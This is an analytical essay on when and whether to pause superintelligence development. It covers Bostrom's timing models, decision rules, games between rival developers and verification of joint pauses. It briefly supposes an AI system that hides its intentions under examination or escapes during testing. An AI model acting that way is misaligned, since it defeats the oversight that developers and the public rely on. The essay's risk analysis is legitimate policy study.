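Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which some opponents of superintelligence use. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery brings a much higher risk of dying that day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon, but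 might die first.

The comparison works only if the patient stands for everyone now alive. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. He recognizes that extinction becomes the central concern on the impersonal view, and leaves that analysis for later work.

His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

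(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the left side would be (1 − *x*) × 60 and the threshold would fall to about 33 percent. It would rise to about 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrary. He had included the model because some critics of AI suggest that even a moderate risk of extinction must shorten people's expected lives. The model's arithmetic refutes that claim if superintelligence can stop aging. But the model compares launching now only with never launching, which few supporters of a pause need to defend.

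### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In this version, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year before the launch, and research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting makes sense as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. His solution implies that people should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

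(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of about 19 percent. The launch point is 3.4 percent if research removes half the remaining risk each year, and 69 percent if it removes 1 percent. The initial risk affects how long it takes to reach the launch point but not the launch point itself.

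The table gives some of Bostrom's waiting times. The times in brackets are based on a 3 percent discount rate, which means people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
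| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The longest waits occur when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but real progress. A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast, and waiting is often pointless if research is very slow.

Discounting favors caution because most of the promised years are centuries away. At 3 percent, 40 years of ordinary life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. The threshold in the launch-or-never model then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, or to about 72 percent if life after the launch is twice as good. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. If this preference is moderately strong, at a level taken from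 health economics, the waits lengthen somewhat but the pattern is the same.

The constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A 2.5 percent yearly rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but among eight billion people it would mean nearly 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. Most living people are in little danger of dying in the next few years. At the actual death rate, with research removing 10 percent of the risk a year, the launch point would begin at about 6 percent instead of 19. Someone who started with a 20 percent risk would then wait several years instead of eight months.

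### A fast approach and a late pause

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time before developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence) from any pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. The rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months, falls to 25 percent for a year, and slows to 5 percent and finally 2 percent. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years.

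If people could also speed up development in that scenario, they would do best to build AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

Gan's model of risk ceilings favors an early pause rather than a late one. The main difference is that Gan counts the danger of running powerful models along the way, while Bostrom assigns all the danger from AI to a single launch. Bostrom's late pause requires that researchers can study a finished system without exposing the world to it. If the system could escape during testing, or someone could steal it, much of the danger would come before the launch.

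Bostrom also models safety tests. The model starts by treating seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent as equally likely, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Developers launch after encouraging results and wait after bad ones. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. These results favor a pause whose length depends on evidence over one with a fixed end date, if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

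He warns that real pauses could go wrong in more than a dozen ways. A pause that came too early might seem pointless in hindsight and make people unwilling to pause again. Rules drafted in haste might slow useful products without reducing the danger, and an exemption for national security could move the work into military programs with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended.

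Some of these problems depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favors a pause by a leading developer that uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. At the start of 2026, he estimated any such lead at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of outlasting its purpose. A worldwide prohibition could avoid the military exemption, but if governments never lifted it, development could not continue anywhere.

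One supporter of a pause replied in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many of these warnings describe failed pauses. The supporter argued that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no sudden leap. That is a fair point about what a pause should include, but a regulator can only attempt a pause and has to allow for the chance that it fails.

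### What the argument does to each decision rule

Bostrom maximizes expected value rather than using a worst-case rule, though his later models add some risk aversion. His numbers can still illustrate what the other rules imply when the lost benefits are people's lives. The table gives the average remaining years of life for people now alive, using his constant death rate. The third option is to wait one year, learn whether AI is safe, and launch only if it is.

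| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 1,366 | 40 | 40 | 34 |

Maximin ranks launching now last, because dying in 40 years is better than dying today. It ranks never launching and waiting a year equally, although waiting could bring another 1,326 years of life. The argument about lost benefits therefore removes much of the justification for using maximin, even though it doesn't reverse the rule's verdict. Rawls defended the rule for people who care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, but here everyone now alive dies under that minimum, and hardly anyone is indifferent to centuries of healthy life.

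The choice that minimax regret selects depends on the available options and on how many years AI would add. If the only choices are now or never, it selects launching, because wrongly abstaining loses 1,360 years and wrongly launching loses 40. If AI would add only 20 years, wrongly abstaining loses just 20, so the rule selects never. Once the informative wait is available, the rule selects it, and would select any such wait shorter than about 14 months (or nearly four years at actual death rates).

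Worst-case expected value also favors launching over never launching unless some credible estimate of the risk exceeds 97 percent. At a 30 percent risk, launching yields 980 years on average.

The result of applying catastrophic precaution depends on what counts as a catastrophe. About 62 million people die each year from ordinary causes, more than in most disasters that governments prepare for. If the harm threshold covers any preventable loss on that scale, both launching and abstaining exceed it, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either. If it covers only sudden or irreversible harm to humanity as a whole, a pause does not meet it, but supporters then have to explain why 62 million separate deaths a year matter less.

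The standing example values safe AI at 100 and the catastrophe at −1,000. In Bostrom's figures, the gain is 34 times the loss, since each person stands to gain 1,360 years and lose 40. If the catastrophe stays at −1,000, safe AI is therefore worth +34,000. If licensing gave up a fifth of this, the chance of danger would have to be above about 88 percent for licensing to have a higher expected value than proceeding. But if licensing only delayed the benefits by a year, it would give up about 850 points, and the threshold would fall to about 47 percent, or about 22 percent at actual death rates. In Bostrom's model, a short delay gives up about a fortieth of what permanent abstention does, so his argument is far stronger against a ban than against a brief pause.

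### Future generations and consent

All of these results leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom took the opposite approach in 2003, when he argued that, from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Suppose again that AI risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Counting only people now alive, the best wait is eight months. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the best wait is about 29 years. It is longer because individual deaths no longer count against waiting, since other people are born.

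Binder (2021) modeled the problem in this impersonal way in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept greater risks. An impersonal view can therefore allow deploying AI before it is nearly certain to be safe, but it accepts much less danger than Bostrom's model does.

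Even modest concern for future people makes the wait much longer. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the first timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait reduces the AI risk to about 6 percent and life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years, which is still 25 times what people have now.

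In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of subject and accuses him of motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which a writer suggests a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that they should do so if only people now alive count. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström considers everyone's consent too much to ask, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's life.

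Bostrom answered similar objections in the forum discussion. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethical view, like a faction in a "moral parliament", and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He accepted that people might quote the paper in a motte-and-bailey way. On consent, he said that a patient decides whether to have surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that anyone can likewise analyze the timing of AI without settling who should decide it.

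That answer defends the analysis but weakens the comparison with surgery. A patient who accepts a 20 percent risk of death imposes it on nobody else, whereas a developer who launches superintelligence imposes it on everyone, including people who would refuse. The paper shows that people's reasons to refuse would differ, because the old, sick and poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse-off shortens the best timeline. But averaging everyone's interests cannot show that a healthy 20-year-old should accept the same gamble as a dying 80-year-old.

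### Extinction and many separate deaths

Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A participant in a discussion of the paper objected that the models then treat a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but the first gamble is arguably worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children and carry on what people value.

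Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, even if the results were the same. The second deal also produces extremely unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the second deal, but they do not explain why the first would be acceptable. They also show, as the objection claims, that total years of life are an incomplete measure of what is at stake.

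People care about some things that would be lost only if everyone died. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit listed wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom considers love for relatives in his paper but expects it to roughly cancel out, since people who want their grandchildren to be safe may also want their grandparents to be cured. That argument works for relatives who are already alive but does not cover the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom said belongs in an analysis he has yet to write.

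Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strongly people hold that wish. One side cited falling birth rates, weak action on climate change and a survey whose respondents, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. The other side answered that practically any politician would be horrified by a future in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Both can be right, because a person may spend little on future generations and still refuse to gamble away their existence. Häggström expects that most people would reject the question, rather than name a percentage, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000.

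The benefits are also less certain than they are in the models. Superintelligence might not extend life for everyone, since a few people could keep the treatments for themselves, and some outcomes might be worse than death. Less dangerous AI or ordinary medical research might also slow aging without superintelligence. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates before the launch fell as low as he expects them to be afterward. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that progress so far has been slow. A regulator who could restrict general systems while permitting specialized medical AI would lose less by waiting.

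### Growth and the value of longer lives

Economists have studied the same trade-off with income in place of centuries of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner should accept far more total risk.

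A simplified, one-time version of the choice shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in that year, and AI would permanently multiply their consumption by 10 or 1,000. The table shows the highest risk of extinction they should accept under three assumptions about the value of getting richer.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Consumption × 10 | Consumption × 1,000 | Consumption × 10 and lives twice as long |
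|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 28% | 54% | 64% |
| Half the last doubling | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | 8% | 8% | 54% |

In the lower two rows, going from ten times to a thousand times today's consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, because people already have most of the benefits money can bring. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so doubling the length of life raises the acceptable risk above 50 percent in every row. Bostrom's high thresholds therefore come mainly from longevity, and someone who expects AI to bring great wealth but little extra life has much less reason to accept them.

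Jones's earlier work supports the same reasoning. As societies get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health, because extra purchases lose value faster than extra years of life do. Safety then becomes a luxury good, and under some assumptions a rich society should slow its own growth to protect itself. This would make caution more attractive to rich countries than to poor ones, whose people still have much to gain from higher consumption. A worldwide pause would impose the rich countries' preference on everyone, but everyone would also bear the risk of a launch by a developer in a rich country.

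### Whether a pause could be undone

A pause meant to be brief sacrifices little only if it ends. Bostrom fears that a moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", and suggests two ways this might happen without anyone intending it. People often resolve to do something unpleasant and then put it off, and officials might do the same each time they were due to launch superintelligence. The officials might also always be people who were neither very old nor very sick, and each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

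*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* goes further and argues that governments would extend a temporary moratorium by default, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments required proof, developers might not be able to provide it for decades or even centuries. Meanwhile, the growing stock of computing power would make ending the pause more dangerous, since developers could suddenly use all of it.

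There are also strong pressures to end a pause. Bostrom thinks competition between several developers or countries would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries mainly about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. Patients, investors and armed forces would have reasons to demand a restart. His timing model does not lead to endless delay either, although one participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected it would. If the best wait today is three years, then after a year of successful research the best wait is two years.

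The size of the loss depends largely on the conditions for lifting the pause. The supporter of a pause who answered Bostrom's warnings expects governments to lift it once there is a global consensus that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking. Requiring consensus would give holdouts great power to prolong the pause. A pause that expired unless governments voted to renew it would be easier to end.

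For people now alive, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. If it were certain to end, it would clearly be worthwhile. But on Bostrom's figures, it raises their life expectancy only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 3 percent, or below about 5 percent at actual death rates.

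However, whether a loss is permanent depends on whose interests count. A pause of 100 years would outlast nearly everyone alive today, so for them it would be as final as a ban. For humanity it would be a long delay, because later generations could still choose to build superintelligence, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make that choice. The irreversible harm principle therefore supports a pause more strongly for people who count future generations than for those who count only the living.

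## Rival developers and other threats to human survival

The running example has only one developer, so a pause is enough to prevent a catastrophe. In practice, a government can stop its own companies but not a foreign rival. How much this weakens the case for a pause depends on what the rival would do, and each possibility adds a different state to the decision table.

Suppose first that a rival will build dangerous AI whatever the regulator does. Every option is then worth −1,000 in that state.

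| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Rival builds dangerous AI regardless | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 990 |
| License and pace | +80 | −60 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 50 |
| Pause | 0 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |

Maximin no longer favors any option, because all three have the same worst outcome. Minimax regret still selects licensing and pacing, because a loss that no option could have avoided again adds no regret.

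Followers of maximin can break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, an extension called leximin. These are −1,000 for proceeding, −60 for licensing and −10 for a pause, so the rule again selects the pause. On this reasoning, the regulator should ignore a state it cannot affect and guard against the worst outcome it can prevent. But the tie-breaker applies only to exact ties. As before, if proceeding scored one point higher in the state the regulator cannot affect, maximin would select proceeding. If a pause delayed the rival a little, maximin would select the pause without a tie-breaker.

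Now replace that state with one in which slowing down hands the lead to a more reckless rival.

| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Slowing hands the lead to a reckless rival | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | +100 | −1,000 | −500 | −1,000 | 990 |
| License and pace | +80 | −60 | −700 | −700 | 200 |
| Pause | 0 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 500 |

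Both rules now select licensing and pacing, and expected value also shifts toward that option. With a 70 percent chance that AI is dangerous and a 30 percent chance that it is safe, a pause had the highest expected value. If 5 percentage points move from the safe state to the reckless-rival state, licensing has the same expected value as a pause.

These results are for a pause by one country. A joint pause with the rival is a different option, so it needs its own row. Suppose verified joint restraint removes most of the danger from the reckless rival but leaves some risk of cheating.

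| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Reckless rival | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | +100 | −1,000 | −500 | −1,000 | 990 |
| License and pace alone | +80 | −60 | −700 | −700 | 650 |
| Pause alone | 0 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Joint licensing and pacing | +80 | −60 | −100 | −100 | 50 |
| Joint pause | 0 | −10 | −50 | −50 | 100 |

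Maximin and minimax regret both rank joint restraint above anything one country can do alone, though maximin again selects a pause and minimax regret again selects licensing. The objection that a pause would only help China therefore applies to pausing alone. It applies to a joint pause only if China would refuse to join or could cheat.

### Whether rivals would hold back

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that this view may be too pessimistic. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

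In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent and the balance of power is somewhere in between. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 20, the intermediate balance of power at 60 and extinction at 0.

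- If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 8.
- If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 54.

Each side therefore wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. The situation can remain stable whether both sides race or both hold back, so expecting a rival to race can cause a race.

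In the example, cooperation fails if the country values a world led by its rival at less than about 11 and the shared outcome is still halfway between, because the country will then rush even if the rival holds back. It will also rush if it thinks rushing carries only a 1 percent risk of extinction, because rushing is then worth 99. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that does not believe in the danger may race regardless and may not even want a joint slowdown. The wide disagreement about the probability of catastrophe therefore makes it harder to cooperate with rivals as well as to choose a policy at home.

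*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at 60 percent of full speed. If both firms instead kept pace with safety, their profits would grow by 6 percent a year, so racing would be more profitable only if its danger were equivalent to a hazard below 4 percent a year.

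A firm might gain by pulling ahead alone even when it and its rival would both do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, either racing or pacing can be stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favor pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But both players in their model know how high the hazard is, and real governments do not.

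The race between companies in one country is easier to control. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership, using the same 18-month scenario as the studies of computing power and risk ceilings. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximize the companies' joint expected profits, would extend the 18 months to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If the chance at full speed were 25 percent, a common limit would reduce it to about 4 percent.

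If only one company adopts the common limit, the others cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what binding every company would achieve. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the prize for arriving first. This is partly built into the model, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed.

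In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. In the model, the accord therefore leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove that incentive, because no company could get ahead, but it would also help foreign rivals.

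### How long a lead lasts

A country that slows its companies needs to know how far behind its rival is. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a six-month lead. These figures are judgments about a generic leader and follower, not measurements of the American lead over China.

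A follower can need longer than the length of the lead to catch up because some of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. In Gan's model, this learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap closes. Write *u* for the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With constant research speeds:

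catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

A six-month lead allows a pause of six months if all the follower's progress comes from its own research. If about four fifths comes from the leader, *u* is about 3.9 and the same lead allows a pause of 12 months. The leader's pause then slows the follower too, so the regulator's choice would make some difference even to a rival determined to race.

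Better security at the leading companies could give them more time before a rival catches up. In the full model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to about 15 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents controls on advanced chips, adds only about 1.3 months.

The next table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the first country to reach the final level of AI ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other's program. In the last column, the other country continues its program and creates its own danger.

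| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of computing power and devotes 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A pause by the leader alone looks surprisingly good in the middle column. A joint pause of the same length would lower the chance only slightly further, to 27 percent. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. Gan also allowed at most 12 months of delay in the plan that combined a risk ceiling with a deadline.

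The risk ceiling makes the world more dangerous even though it lowers the risk from the leader's AI, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent. It slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up. A limit that lets the leader move steadily throughout avoids some of this, but it cannot be as strict as the one a country without rivals would choose. The common limit that reduced the risk to 6 percent in the model of competing companies would let a foreign follower overtake after about 14 months.

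The last column shows the risk of relying on any of these policies alone. If the winner cannot or will not stop the follower's program, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. Much of that risk comes from Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the two are equally productive, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's 12-month pause falls from 94 to 62 percent. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore protect both countries.

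### Verifying a joint pause as computing power grows

A joint pause can fail if either country cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how the temptation to cheat changes while both countries comply. Their models stay the same, but their stocks of computing power keep growing. A secret program that starts later therefore needs less time to overtake the other country, which leaves less time to detect it and respond.

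Gan gives each country four possible payoffs: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors find a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and a finding helps only if it comes within the response window of *w* months. A cheating country is therefore caught in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, in which case it gets the race payoff of 1.0.

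Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when:

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Time a secret program needs to catch up | Value of the joint pause after paying for monitoring |
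|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19, when its value falls below the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own program after a finding, the agreement lasts less than 11 months. A verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research extends the agreement to about 25 months, because the joint pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

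Closely matched countries have more difficulty making an agreement work. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and does not depend on the leader's findings, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement then works at the baseline cost of monitoring.

These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose only to illustrate the argument. Overtaking the paused leader is also decisive in the game, even though in the calibration the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. When Gan uses the scenario's own much higher risks, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting rather than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to respond is then not credible, and an agreement is possible only from about month 6 to month 10.

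The dates are less reliable than the general point that an agreement limiting only AI models becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, which is long enough to need cheaper monitoring or stronger terms. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also stopped that growth would keep it from shrinking.

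Deterrence also falls short of what a worst-case rule requires. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats has a 68 percent chance of success. A rational government complies because cheating isn't worth the risk, but one that miscalculates would probably get away with it. A regulator who uses maximin and counts undetected cheating as a possible state of the world must assign the joint pause the same worst outcome as a unilateral pause.

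### Carlsmith's assessment of restraint

Carlsmith supports restraint but expects international restraint to last years rather than decades. Frontier AI depends on specialized chips, a few suppliers and large data centers, which a coalition of governments could monitor, but better algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret program with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, but AI that does AI research could speed it up.

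Restarting development safely is also difficult. Within one country, companies could submit evidence of safety to a neutral regulator that keeps their methods secret. But an international body would have staff from rival countries, so the United States might expect its most valuable algorithms to reach China as soon as it applied for approval. Those algorithms could then help illegal projects and shorten the time a pause can last. A treaty that stopped all development would avoid this problem at first but would have no way to approve safe systems later.

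Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation, because governments already resolve conflicts between private companies and require detailed safety evidence for aircraft and nuclear power. He thinks political will could change as AI transforms daily life, and cites the Allied mobilization in the Second World War to show what countries can do. He recommends starting now to build the ability to slow down, and using it if the evidence requires it. He also wants technical safety work to continue, since a pause of a few years helps only if researchers use the time well.

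Some of the gains from restraint do not require an agreement. A leading developer can slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A developer can also drop out of the race because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if another developer will take that risk. Decision rules that compare only outcomes give no weight to that refusal.

### What the winner of a race would win

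The argument for racing assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds. In the reckless-rival state, proceeding is worth −500 and a pause −1,000, so proceeding is 500 points better. If the winner would lose control too, proceeding is also worth −1,000. If licensing is no better, the table returns to its first version, in which every option leads to catastrophe in that state. Minimax regret then selects licensing, and maximin with the tie-breaker selects the pause.

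Carlsmith's example already includes much of this danger, since the country that reaches superintelligence first has only an even chance of survival. When both countries race in Gan's scenario, the leader's own AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. These figures are assumptions or follow from assumptions, but they show that a person can take a foreign rival seriously and still consider their own country's program the larger danger.

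The worst-case rules support racing only if the regulator removes the original dangerous state from the list. If only the safe and reckless-rival states remain, the worst outcomes are −500 for proceeding, −700 for licensing and −1,000 for a pause, and both maximin and minimax regret select proceeding. To remove the dangerous state, the regulator must be confident that its own developers can control their AI, and a rival's recklessness is not evidence that they can.

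### AI and other existential risks

Even without a rival, a pause leaves people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) combines Toby Ord's estimates of the existential risk this century from engineered pandemics and some other human-caused dangers. The total is about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. The paper argues that an early superintelligence under human control could help people survive the other dangers, but if it came late, people would face those dangers first and then the risk from AI.

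Whether a delay improves humanity's chances of survival depends on how fast research reduces the danger from AI and how fast other risks accumulate. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile if research in that time reduces the danger from AI from 10 percent to less than about 9. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily reduce AI risk by more than they add in other risks. But those other risks continue during a pause, which is a reason not to require near-certainty about safety before lifting it.

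The best delay is shorter when other dangers pose a higher risk of extinction. The earlier calculation, in which a 29-year wait was best for humanity's survival, assumed that these dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction and that a successful launch ends them. If that chance is 1 percent, the best wait falls to about eight years, and launching then carries a risk of nearly 9 percent.

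Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case for speed. They first consider the yearly risk of catastrophe from living with a given level of technology. If that risk is 0.1 percent, taking 100 years to move on to something safer brings a total risk of about 9.5 percent, while taking 50 years brings about 4.9 percent. Faster progress therefore reduces the total risk as long as the world eventually becomes safe, even if each new technology is temporarily more dangerous. If the world never becomes safe, a catastrophe will eventually happen, whether progress is fast, slow or permanently stopped at a dangerous level.

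Later technology might be safer because richer people spend more on safety, as in Jones's work. In that case, risk could rise and then fall, as pollution often does when countries develop.

Risk per advance works like Gan's step hazard. In the earlier example of 50 models, the total risk is about 22 percent whether developers take five years or fifty, though stopping early avoids the risk from the remaining steps. If taking several steps at once makes each one more dangerous, going faster increases the total. The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026) that the safest rate of progress may be limited in that case, but is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. Its abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high".

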